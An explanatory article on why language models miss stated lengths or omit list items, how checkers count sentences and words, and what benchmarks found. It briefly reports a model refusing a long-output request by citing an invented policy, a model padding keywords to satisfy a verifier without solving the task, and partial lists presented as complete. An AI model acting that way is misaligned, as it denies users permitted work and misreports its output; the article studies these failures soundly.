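# Missed length limits and incomplete lists in language-model output

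## What are length failures and completeness failures?

A length failure is an answer from a language model that is longer or shorter than its instructions allow. A completeness failure is an answer that leaves out some of the items when the request was for all of them. Both occur in chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in the software that companies build on the same models. In that software, a product description may have to fit a 160-character field, or a lawyer may need every contract that expires in June.

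The request "In exactly three sentences, name every month with 31 days" sets a length and asks for a complete list. Suppose a model answers, "January, March and May have 31 days. So do July and August. October has 31 as well. December does too." This answer names all seven months but uses four sentences, which is a length failure. Now suppose it answers, "January, March and May have 31 days. So do July and August. December does too." This answer has three sentences but omits October, which is a completeness failure. Every sentence in both answers is true, so checking the sentences one at a time would not reveal either failure.

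### The two demands

A length constraint is an instruction that sets an exact, maximum or minimum number of words, sentences, characters or tokens (the units in which a model writes, explained below) for an output. A very short answer satisfies almost any maximum, and a model can reach a minimum by continuing to write, provided it has room. An exact number is harder to meet because the output can be either too long or too short. "About 200 words" is looser, and whether 230 words satisfies it depends on the tolerance the scorer chooses.

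For lists, a match is an item that satisfies the condition in the request, here a month with 31 days. Recall is the share of all matches that the answer contains. Precision is the share of items in the answer that are matches. The answer without October has a recall of six out of seven and perfect precision. An answer that named all twelve months would have perfect recall but a precision of seven out of twelve.

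A reader can check precision by testing each item in the answer against the condition. Checking recall also requires a reference list, the list of matches used to score the answer, because the answer doesn't show which items are missing. The reference list for months can be taken from any calendar, but somebody has to build one for a request such as "every lawsuit that mentions this drug".

### How a model writes, and how it stops

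A token is often a word or part of a word. In its technical description of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI says the tokens come from a method called Byte Pair Encoding. The method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that most often occur together, so common words become one token and rare words become several. Tokens therefore do not match the words and characters that people usually count.

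A language model writes one token at a time. It uses the request and the text written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The output ends when the software picks a special end token, so this process doesn't fix the length in advance.

Let $h_k$ be the chance that a model ends its answer after sentence $k$, given that it has got that far. The chance of exactly three sentences is then $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)h_3$, which is high only if the model is very unlikely to stop after each of the first two sentences and nearly certain to stop after the third. A toy model with a one-third chance of stopping after every sentence writes three sentences on average, but only $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3}$ of its answers, about 15%, have exactly three. To do better, a model has to vary its chance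 of stopping with the number of sentences it has already written.

Whether an answer meets a length limit or completes a list depends on the whole text, so no single next token can ensure either. In the four-sentence answer about the months, the model gave October its own sentence. By the end of that sentence, it could only stop and omit December or continue and break the length limit. Both answers end with "December does too," but only one list is complete, because the earlier text differs. Small error rates also compound over a long list. If a model included each match with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, it would name all seven months 81% of the time and all of 100 matches about 5% of the time.

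Two limits are separate from this process. The context window is the largest number of tokens, request and output together, that a model can handle at once. For gpt-oss it is 131,072. The output limit caps how many tokens the model may produce in one answer, and can be set by the company that runs the model or the programmer who calls it. These limits usually leave plenty of room for the answer. According to a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How do the models handle input sizes over the context window length?*, the GPT-5 series has a window of 400,000 tokens, of which the input may take 272,000. That leaves at least 128,000 for the output, far more than the models tend to write.

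In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and those steps use tokens from the same allowance. The forum user reported that when a cap cut a GPT-5 model short, one of OpenAI's two programming interfaces returned whatever part of the answer existed, while the other returned nothing and billed all the tokens as reasoning.

A token cap differs from a request for a short answer because it ends the text wherever the text happens to be. OpenAI's help page about response length lists token caps and clear instructions as separate tools. The model cannot plan around a cap unless someone tells it the number. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) committed to sending the model a message about the cap if a programmer set an unusual one.

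### Four causes that look alike

A wrong length or a partial list has at least four possible causes, and the output looks much the same whichever one produced it. A remedy for one cause may not help with another.

The model may be unable to keep track of what it has written. It might write a fourth sentence because its computation did not register that three were already there, or leave out October because nothing in the text so far showed that it was missing. In another forum thread, *Can't get a model to follow a specific length / word count*, a user gave the popular version of this explanation, that a model writes parts of words one by one and cannot count as it goes. That is a reasonable guess given how models work, but a forum remark is not evidence that it is correct.

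A model may also stop when it could continue. One user posted an example under the title *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens*. The user had requested about 40,000 tokens of text, less than a third of the model's window. In its written reasoning, the model cited a policy against outputs of more than 5,000 characters or so, added that this was "not exactly" the wording, and then declined. The user blamed OpenAI policies embedded in the model, but OpenAI's published guidance of October 2025 was that a model should generally comply even when a request calls for a long response. A single transcript is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it does show a refusal that a user could easily mistake for a technical limit.

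Training can also push models more mildly towards brevity. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant would produce fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. This change probably improves most conversations, but it could also lead the model to leave items out of a list that should have eighty.

When the output limit cuts an answer off, the text typically breaks in the middle of a sentence or a line of code. Software can detect this because the token count has reached the limit. Qwen's *Adaptive Output Token Escalation Design*, a document from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a program that uses this check. The program starts with a limit of 8,000 tokens and raises it to the model's maximum if an answer reaches it. If the answer is still cut off, the program keeps the partial text and adds a message telling the model to continue, up to three times.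 According to the document, 99% of responses are under 5,000 tokens, so the output limit can explain very few disappointing answers, at least on that traffic.

The remaining cause is the request itself. "In exactly five words, name every month with 31 days" is impossible because the names alone take seven. Ambiguity is more common and harder to notice. In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 text, a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, an American football team in New York or a baseball team in Tokyo. A complete roster for the wrong team would include none of the players the user wanted. Length limits can also be ambiguous, since a heading or an opening pleasantry may or may not count towards three sentences. OpenAI places part of the responsibility on whoever writes the request. In its guide to GPT-5.5, it tells programmers that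 the model interprets prompts literally and that they should define success criteria and stopping rules.

Of the four, losing track and stopping early are the hardest to tell apart from outside, because in both the model produces the end-of-output token and the software records a normal finish. A follow-up such as "Is that all of them?" helps somewhat. If the model then adds October, it was able to produce it. But the question also hints that something is missing, so a better second answer does not establish why the first fell short.

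### Shortfalls that a model reports, hides or denies

The harm from a partial list depends a good deal on how the model presents it. A model that names six months can add that it may have missed one, which gives the reader a reason to check, or it can call the list complete, which discourages checking. Giving the six months without comment is closer to false assurance than it looks, because the request was for every month and a reader will naturally assume the list is complete.

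OpenAI's October 2025 text includes an example about length, in which a user asks for a poem whose lines each have exactly 9 or 13 syllables. OpenAI marked a draft as compliant when it came with a note that the user "may want to double check" the syllables, and marked a similar draft without the note as a violation because the count was so uncertain. OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Partial lists are hard to place in this ranking because their usefulness depends on the task. A list covering six months out of seven, with a warning, is much better than nothing for someone planning a rota, but a partial list may be worth very little to a lawyer who has to hand over every relevant email.

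A warning that a list may be incomplete does not show that the model detected an omission. A model could attach the same caveat to every list, complete or not, and the reader would learn nothing from it. OpenAI's text discouraged excessive hedging and disclaimers because they waste the reader's time. A specific note, such as "I stopped at the letter M", is more useful because it lets the reader know where to resume.

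### What developers say models should do

*Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the first version, lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviors. By October 2025, OpenAI had expanded this line into a full guideline with worked examples. Under the guideline, models should take on laborious tasks without complaint, prefer a finished piece of work over a partial one, and avoid answers that a token limit would interrupt.

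One example was a request for all the weeks between 27 November 2023 and 4 May 2024. OpenAI's compliant answer writes them all out, with a note that the last week runs a day past the end of the range. Offering only the number of weeks counts as a violation. (The compliant answer has a slip of its own: it starts the last week on "Mon 4/28", which was a Sunday. Long, dull lists are easy to get wrong.)

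In another example, the task was to rename the variables in a file of more than 1,024 tokens, but the answer could have only 1,024. The approved answer explains the limit, delivers the first part and offers to continue. OpenAI rejected three alternatives: running out of tokens in the middle, refusing, and writing an abridged version that shows the general pattern. It rejected the abridged version even though that answer openly states that it is abridged.

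That wording is no longer current. OpenAI published a new edition, organized around five values, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of the detailed style guidance and left style to adapt to what people prefer. The 2025 guideline on length was one of the style rules, so its examples may no longer apply.

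Some broader principles in the new edition do apply to length and completeness. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the changes, preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. The model also should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. If a model has inferred that a user likes short answers, and the user asks for every month, it should therefore still list every month. Similarly, a single request for three sentences should not limit later answers to that length.

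OpenAI's March post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had already described depth and format as things users may explicitly steer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions and found the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged".

Mowshowitz also found an extended discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possible readings if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes models going beyond "just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". This could lead a model to miss a strict count, since it might decide that a user who wrote "three sentences" only wanted something brief. The word "exactly" in a request leaves little room for that reading,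 and the rule on explicit instructions also supports following the stated count.

The principles most relevant to unfinished work are honesty and care. Newsroom America summarizes them as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about" and doing work people can rely on. A list of six months presented as complete would violate both principles, though this example is not OpenAI's.

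Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for Claude and says all its other guidance and training should agree with it. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A norm about character or virtue gives a verifier, a program that decides by fixed rules whether an output meets a constraint, fewer specifics to check than a worked example about weeks or variable names does.

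Anthropic writes that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and that the company will be open about the differences, for example in its system cards. OpenAI stated with the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Its March post had given several reasons for such gaps: training can lag behind a new text, can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and can never cover every situation that comes up in use.

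## How should compliance with a stated length be checked and scored?

To check a length, a program counts the sentences or words in the answer and compares the count with the number in the request. Counting is the harder step because punctuation and spacing do not consistently mark where sentences and words end, so two reasonable programs can return different counts for the same text.

### What counts as a sentence or a word

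The simplest sentence splitter, a program that divides text into sentences, cuts wherever a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before a space, so it can miscount sentences that contain abbreviations. Google Research's *instructions_util_test.py*, which tests Google's counting code, includes a text that begins "The U.S.A has many Ph.D. students." and has one more sentence, about the students' websites. The simplest splitter returns three sentences, one of which is just the word "students", but Google's splitter must return two to pass the test. If a user had asked for exactly two sentences, the choice of splitter would determine whether this text was judged to comply.

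The same problem came up in a test on NC Bench (2025), a website that publishes tests of language models. The test asked Claude Sonnet 4 to open a murder mystery using only five-word sentences. The model wrote fifteen sentences, and the eighth was "Mrs. Whitmore lay there motionless." The scorer counted this as one five-word sentence, as a human reader would. Only the last sentence, which had ten words, was wrong, so the score was 14 out of 15, or 93.33%. The crude splitter would have cut the eighth sentence into "Mrs." and a four-word remainder, lowering the score to 13 out of 16, or 81%. A scorer that graded the answer as a whole would have given it zero, because the test required every sentence to have five words.

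Better splitters learn or list the common abbreviations. Punkt, a ready-trained splitter in the Python library NLTK, finds three sentences in a sample text that mentions "Mr. Smith and Johann S. Bach", where the crude splitter finds five. A splitter's rules can also change between versions. Version 1.5.2 of the Python package *sentence segmentation and word tokenization tools* stopped splitting after "U.S." before a capital letter, according to its changelog, which keeps "U.S. Air Force" in one piece. Applied literally, the new rule also joins "She moved to the U.S. He stayed in France." into a single sentence. *Sentence Boundary Detection* (Read, Dridan and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the splitters of its day and found that earlier results were hard to compare or reproduce and that little was known about how the task varied between types of text.

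Chat answers are full of headings and bullet points, which often have no final punctuation. In NLTK's sample, a line break does not end a sentence. By that method, a list of the seven months with 31 days, written as seven bullets under a heading with no full stops, would count as one sentence. The heading's words would also be included in the word count.

Programs also count words differently. In Google Research's tests, the correct count for the sentence "Hyphenated-word has two word counts." is six, but a program that splits at spaces finds five. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test requests) about length, counts each unbroken run of English letters, digits and straight apostrophes as a word. "Well-known" is therefore two words, and so is "1,000". "It's" is one word if the apostrophe is straight and two if it is curly. These differences are small,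 but a 100-word text with six hyphenated compounds has 106 words if each compound counts as two.

Chinese has no spaces between words, so splitting at spaces does not work for counting them. Zhang and colleagues count each Chinese character as one unit, although 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), for example, has four characters and is usually taken as two words. They say this keeps results comparable between Chinese and English. That seems optimistic, because a target of 1,000 units requires less content in Chinese than in English.

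### Checking by fixed rules

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a Google benchmark made only of instructions that a short program can check. Its 541 prompts are built from 25 kinds of instruction, such as avoiding commas or answering in capital letters. A few kinds specify length in words, sentences, paragraphs or bullet points.

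Fu, Gu and colleagues' *MathIF* (2025), a benchmark that attaches constraints to mathematics problems, reuses much of IFEval's code. The sentence check in that copy supports only two relations, "less than" and "at least", so IFEval never tests for an exact number of sentences. In Google Research's *instructions test*, a text of four sentences fails "less than 4" and passes "at least 4". The test text is made up of strings such as "xx,x!", which the program counts as sentences.

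Paragraphs and bullet points have exact targets. One of the paragraph instructions avoids ambiguity by telling the model which divider to put between paragraphs. The check ignores a stray divider at the start or end, but a response fails if it has two dividers with nothing between them. The code counts every line that begins with a single asterisk or a hyphen as a bullet point. Items in a numbered list therefore don't count, but a row of three hyphens, which many models use as a horizontal line, does.

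Minimums and maximums are much easier to meet than exact targets. If a model's answers are equally likely to have any length from 80 to 120 words, 51% of them will satisfy "at least 100 words" and only 2% will have exactly 100. In LIFEBench, OpenAI's o3-mini had the best score on exact targets, 75.4 out of 100, but it scored 97.0 on minimums and 99.5 on maximums. A high IFEval score is therefore weak evidence that a model can write exactly three sentences.

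IFEval scores each answer in two ways. Strict scoring checks the answer as the model wrote it. Loose scoring passes the answer if any of eight versions of it passes. The versions are the possible combinations of three optional edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic type, removing the first line, and removing the last line. Loose scoring is meant to keep an answer from failing because of an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", which most users would not count as part of the text.

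Loose scoring can pass answers that are far over a word limit. Suppose a user asks for fewer than 100 words and gets three paragraphs of 60 words, each on one line. The answer fails strict scoring with 180 words, but passes loose scoring because removing its first and last lines leaves 60. Zhou and colleagues warn about errors of this kind and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Loose scoring doesn't help an answer meet a minimum, because deleting lines can only lower the count. For an exact target or a range, it checks up to four different lengths, any one of which may happen to fit.

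Compliance can also be scored per prompt or per instruction. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a runnable version of the benchmark, gives an example prompt with three instructions: write a summary of at least 300 words, use no commas, and highlight at least three sections. A model that writes 250 words and gets the rest right has followed two of the three instructions but scores zero on the prompt. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently, follows all three in 73% of cases. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 scored 76.9% per prompt under strict scoring and 85.4% per instruction under loose scoring, on the same answers.

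None of these totals isolates length, so measuring length compliance requires the score for that category. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the IFEval results of a small open model, a version of Tülu 3, which scored 81.1% overall but only 68.6% on the length instructions.

The same researchers built IFBench because models had become too well adapted to IFEval's 25 instructions. Models with as few as two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored above 80% on IFEval, while leading models of early 2025 scored below 50% on IFBench. The new test has 58 other constraints and 300 prompts, most of them previously unreleased requests from real users. Its length constraints are also stricter. One sets both a minimum and a maximum number of words. Another requires each sentence to be a fixed number of words longer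 than the one before, so with a step of two the sentences might have 5, 7 and 9 words. If the checking program treats the period in "Dr." as the end of a sentence, it will miscount and fail a correct answer.

Ai2, which made IFBench, generally reports the per-prompt loose score. This score is reasonable for format constraints, but for the word range it has the weakness described above, and a strict score would be more informative.

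### Measuring how far an answer missed

A pass-or-fail check treats 101 words and 300 words as the same failure when the target is 100. Graded measures separate them. The simplest is the mean absolute error, the average distance from the target regardless of direction:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{output}_i-\text{target}_i\right|$$

If two answers to a request for 100 words have 80 and 120 words, the mean absolute error is 20 words. This measure is hard to interpret when a test mixes targets, because an error of 20 words is negligible for a target of 8,192 words but severe for a target of 16.

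Another option is to count an answer as a match if its length is within a tolerance, say 10% of the target. If the request is for "about 200 words", an answer of 230 is 15% over, so it passes at a tolerance of 20% and fails at 10%. A single word can also change the result. With a target of 100 words and a 10% tolerance, 110 words pass and 111 fail. Percentage tolerances are of little use for small counts. Ten percent of three sentences is less than one sentence, so only an exact match passes.

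LIFEBench uses a relative measure, Length Deviation:

$$LD=\frac{\text{output}-\text{target}}{\text{target}}$$

An answer of 80 words to a request for 100 has an LD of −20%, and one of 120 words has an LD of +20%. The sign shows the direction of the error but makes plain averages misleading, because these two values average to zero, which looks like perfect compliance. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the absolute values when they report exact targets. Outliers can still distort that average. A 2,000-word answer to a request for 16 words has an LD of +12,400%, which can outweigh hundreds of good answers.

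Their second measure, the Length Score, turns LD into a number between 0 and 100. For an exact target it is

$$LS=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5\cdot LD} & \text{if the answer is too short}\\ 100\,e^{-2\cdot LD} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a maximum, any answer within the limit scores 100, and only the second line applies to the rest. For a minimum, any answer that reaches it scores 100, and only the first line applies. With a target of 100 words, the formulas give these scores:

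| Words written | LD | Exactly 100 | At most 100 | At least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50% | 8.2 | 100 | 8.2 |
| 80 | −20% | 36.8 | 100 | 36.8 |
| 95 | −5% | 77.9 | 100 | 77.9 |
| 100 | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 105 | +5% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| 120 | +20% | 67.0 | 67.0 | 100 |
| 150 | +50% | 36.8 | 36.8 | 100 |
| 300 | +200% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 100 |

The original paper's text sets the constant for answers over the target at 2, as above, but its worked examples use 3, giving scores of 22.3 for an answer 50% over and 0.2 for one 200% over. Anyone comparing new results with the published ones should first find out which constant the scoring code used.

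Zhang and colleagues give an answer that is 20% too short the same score as one that is 50% too long. They justify this by saying that short answers take more effort to fix, because a user can delete extra text but has to write what is missing. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they add only that they set the constants in the scoring formula "empirically".

The argument is sound for a draft that somebody will edit, although cutting 120 words to 100 takes more than deleting the last 20, which may contain the conclusion. It is much weaker when software uses the text directly. A 160-character field can hold a short product description but not one of 168 characters, yet that 5% error scores 90.5 on the scale for maximums. For such uses, the score should penalize long answers more heavily than short ones, or simply be pass or fail.

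The asymmetry also rewards aiming too high. If a user asks for 100 words and a model's answers are spread evenly within 20 words on either side of the length it aims for, its average score is about 73 when it aims for 100 words and about 76 when it aims for 109. Training a model on this score would teach it to overshoot slightly. It seems better to weight errors equally in both directions and to report separately how many answers were short and how many were long.

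### Why a judge model should not do the counting

Many evaluations use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. If the judge also checks length, it can report a violation even when its own figures show that the limit was met. One user gave Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, chat logs between a coach and a client and asked, among other things, whether the coach had kept to a maximum of 10 sentences per message. For one log, the model listed 3 sentences for the opening message, 2 or 3 for most of the later ones, and 7 for the last. It still concluded that the coach had consistently exceeded the limit. It made this mistake repeatedly, and in one report it also noted that the coach "never came close to the 10-sentence maximum".

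The counts may well have been right, but the comparison was wrong, since 7 is less than 10. A correct count from a program might not have corrected the verdict. A Learning Commons tool that evaluates sentence structure uses Python code to count the sentences and words, then passes the numbers to a language model. This prevents miscounts. For a length limit, the code should also compare the count with the limit, instead of leaving that to the judge.

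One user's experience with an older model does not show how often judges make this error, and newer models probably make it less often. The case for code doesn't depend on the error rate, though. A program gives the same verdict every time and uses almost no compute. When it is wrong, as with "Mrs.", a reader can find the rule responsible and correct it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) divides constraints into "logic" ones, such as word counts and required keywords, and "semantic" ones, such as tone and topic. Judge models are useful for the semantic constraints, which code cannot check, but they have weaknesses, such as overlooking content missing from an answer.

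*VerIF* (2025) describes a training method that uses both code checks and a judge to reward a model. The trained model scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the code checks and 74.7% without the judge. These figures measure what a model learned from each kind of check, so they are only indirect evidence of which grades more accurately, but they suggest that the two are worth combining.

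### What a fair test reports

A report that a model "followed the length instruction 70% of the time" could describe very different results unless it also gives the unit, the splitter and its version, and the tolerance, which the testers should fix before they see any answers. They should also say what they removed before counting. Ai2, for instance, removes the steps written in reasoning mode, since the length constraint applies only to the answer. Testers should report refusals separately, because a model that declines in forty words to write 8,192 has an LD of about −99.5%, which doesn't measure how well it keeps track of length.

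Scoring one answer per prompt is unreliable, because a model can write three sentences on one attempt and four on the next. Ai2 uses a temperature of zero in the IFBench paper's main setup. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, so this setting makes results easier to repeat but hides the variation that users see at ordinary settings. The company Liquid AI runs the same benchmark but samples each of the 300 prompts five times at a temperature of 0.6 and averages the 1,500 results. However, more samples per prompt cannot make up for a small set of prompts. If the true pass rate is 50%, a test with 300 independent prompts has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so a gap of two points between models could easily be chance.

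The direction of the errors affects the remedy. A model that is always 20% short has the same mean absolute LD, 20%, as one that is 20% short half the time and 20% over the other half. A user of the first model can get 100 words by asking for 125, but no such adjustment works for the second.

Finally, a count doesn't measure the quality of the text. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from a model they had trained heavily on constraints. The prompt was a mathematics problem about a flower shop's profits, with instructions to write at least 972 words, include certain keywords and highlight at least six sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem. A verifier that checks only for word count, keywords and highlights can pass text like this.

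One response is to give no credit to bad text. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses IFEval's strict and loose scores but gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, whatever other instructions it follows. This prevents the flower-shop answer from scoring well, but it also makes the score less useful for measuring length compliance. If the prompt asks for 100 words, an answer of exactly 100 words in the wrong language gets the same zero as a rambling answer of 400.

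Two separate figures are more useful for a study of length. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) reports how often an output satisfies its constraints, which code can check, and how coherent it is, which a judge model scores. The flower-shop answer would do well on the first figure and very badly on the second.

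## How often do models miss a stated length?

The failure rate depends mainly on the kind of limit and the size of the target. In tests published between 2023 and 2026, models usually stayed under a maximum and reached a minimum of a few hundred words. They often missed exact counts, even very small ones, and nearly always wrote too little when asked for many thousands of words. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the results are a better guide to which requests are hard than to how often current models fail.

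### Exact counts from two to ten

The Numerical Planning Benchmark, from the early months of ChatGPT, tests very short lengths. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave models the opening words of a sentence and asked them to finish it with an exact number of additional words, from two to ten, the last of which was also specified. The openings came from romance novels and Reddit short stories, with 100 samples for each number.

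ChatGPT wrote the right number of words 41% of the time. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, reached 64% after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). The small open models Alpaca, Vicuna and Falcon scored 17%, 8% and 13%. ChatGPT ended on the required word in 74% of cases, but it met both conditions in only 36%.

When ChatGPT missed, it always wrote too few words. Its success rate generally fell as the requested number of words rose, dropping suddenly from above 60% at five words to about 40% at six. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, each with an explanation of the count, lowered the success rate slightly, to 37%. Sun and colleagues found that models tended to imitate the length of the examples, which led to wrong counts when none of the examples had the requested length.

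GPT-2's result is more informative because it shows that writing one token at a time, as ChatGPT also does, does not by itself prevent a model from meeting small counts. ChatGPT was far more capable in general but probably had much less training on this task.

In the appendix's tests of larger units, the models received the first and last sentences of a passage and had to write a set number of sentences or paragraphs. ChatGPT got the number of sentences right 38% of the time and the number of paragraphs right 69% of the time. The mean squared error, which averages the squares of the misses, was lower for sentences (1.69) than for paragraphs (3.24). Sun and colleagues describe sentence counts as what the models did best, which is true only by this second measure.

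If the errors are averaged over only the wrong answers, the typical miss is one or two sentences for sentence counts and about three paragraphs for paragraph counts. ChatGPT therefore missed sentence counts more often than paragraph counts, but by a smaller number. The success rate is the relevant measure for a user who needs exactly three sentences.

### Sentence counts in later models

In Deccan AI's *IF Benchmark*, GPT 5.2 High failed to follow 40% of instructions about the number of sentences, and Gemini 3.0 Pro failed to follow 28%. Both models were in use at the start of 2026. They answered the same 278 prompts, and three people scored each answer, with the majority deciding. Deccan AI sells data services, so it has a commercial interest in showing where models fall short.

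These rates don't establish an improvement over ChatGPT's 62% in 2023, because the tests are too different. Deccan AI's prompts often combined several requirements, and some were deliberately contradictory, so a model could miss a sentence count because another instruction ruled it out. Deccan AI doesn't state how many of the 278 prompts set a sentence count. If 25 did, the two rates would mean ten failures and seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

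The order reversed for word counts, where GPT 5.2 High failed 18.8% of the time and Gemini 3.0 Pro 27.4%, with a tolerance of 5% either way. That tolerance probably explains some of the gap between words and sentences, since 5% of a small sentence count is less than one sentence.

Both models were most reliable when asked for a number of items, as in "list exactly 3 points". Numbering the list makes this easier because the last item's number is already in the text when the model either stops or adds another item. Deccan AI recommends asking for a number of items instead of a number of words or sentences when precision matters.

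A test from the bank Capital One is independent of the data industry, although its length limits are looser. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, each with one to 20 requirements. One requirement was to keep paragraphs short, "ideally 2-4 sentences". Compliance ranged from 62% for Qwen3 8B to 91% for Mixtral 8x7B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied 82% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 64%.

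The ranking changed when the requirement was to write two or three paragraphs. Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 99% of the time, and Mixtral 57%. A model that is good at one kind of count may be poor at another, even within the same short email. All seven models complied more than 99% of the time with a maximum of 25 words per sentence, which ordinary business prose rarely exceeds.

The scoring was also lenient. The checking programs marked each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it complied, and Purpura and colleagues counted 0.5 or more as a pass. An email with half its paragraphs at the right length would probably have passed, so the 62% and 64% understate the problem. The researchers ran these tests in November 2025, on models that were not the newest even then.

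### From 16 to 8,192 words

LIFEBench, described earlier, covers a far wider range of length targets. Zhang and colleagues assembled 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarize. They gave each task ten targets, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, and set each target as an exact length, a maximum and a minimum, for 10,800 prompts in total.

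They ran the prompts on 26 models from mid-2025 or earlier. Each model could write up to 65,536 tokens, or its own maximum if that was lower, so a token cap cannot explain short answers from most of them.

On exact targets, only o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average Length Score of 60 or more. The other 23 scored below 60. For a single answer, a score of 60 means a text that is about 10% too short or 25% too long. The averages conceal large differences between short and long targets, as these scores for six of the models show:

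| Model | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average, all ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 55.9 | 66.3 | 63.9 | 60.6 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 57.7 |
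| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2 | 61.6 | 65.2 | 26.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 47.7 |

No model scored above 40 at both 4,096 and 8,192 words. Some came close at one of the two lengths, and o3-mini did fairly well at 4,096 words, but its score fell sharply at 8,192.

Some models also overshot very short targets. When the target was 16 words, five of the 26 models wrote more than twice that on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode had an average error of 131% at this length. A few very long answers probably account for most of that error, because the model scored 58 and would have scored about 7 if every answer had been 131% too long.

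GPT-4o missed the target length by 43% at 2,048 words, 70% at 4,096 and 86% at 8,192. Nearly all of these misses were too short, so its answers were about 1,170, 1,230 and 1,150 words long. Quadrupling the requested length therefore didn't produce longer answers. DeepSeek-R1 shows the same pattern, with answers of roughly 1,300 to 1,400 words for all three targets. Both models seem to have had a usual maximum length that didn't increase with the requested length.

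Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, was accurate for targets up to 256 words but then wrote too much. Its English answers were on average 50% too long at a target of 1,024 words and fell short only at 8,192.

Maximums and minimums gave much higher scores. Nineteen of the 26 models averaged above 90 on maximums, and six did so on minimums. The average for maximums overstates how well models control length, because an ordinary answer already falls within the larger limits. Short maximums are a better test. Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.9 when the maximum was 4,096 words but only 52.8 when it was 16.

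Minimum lengths show the opposite pattern, with scores falling as the requested length grows. For minimums of up to 512 words, 23 of the 26 models scored above 90. At 8,192 words, 18 of them scored below 40. GPT-4o had a perfect score when asked for at least 512 words, but scored 28.2 for at least 2,048 and 1.9 for at least 8,192.

The task and the language also mattered. Of the 26 models, 19 scored lowest on summaries. The documents to be summarized had 10,000 to 15,000 words, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether longer inputs caused the low scores. They cut some of the documents to different lengths and asked the models to continue the text. The scores of 21 models fell as the input grew, by up to 13.6 points.

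Almost all the models did worse in Chinese than in English, and most tended to write too much in Chinese. A company that checks length compliance only with short English prompts could therefore underestimate how often the same model will miss a stated length when summarizing long Chinese reports.

### Requests for book-length text

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues asked for at least 32,768 words, or less if a model's output limit was lower. They left out the summaries, discarded outputs that repeated themselves, and counted only each model's longest answers, which favors the models. Seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached their target in the longest tenth of their answers. Only two, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B, did so across the longest quarter. The Qwen models had relatively small output limits, so their targets may have been lower.

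Among the models that failed, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and some Qwen models were held back by an output limit. The others stopped well before their developers' stated maximum. Those maximums are accurate technical limits, but they are a poor guide to how much a model will write in one response.

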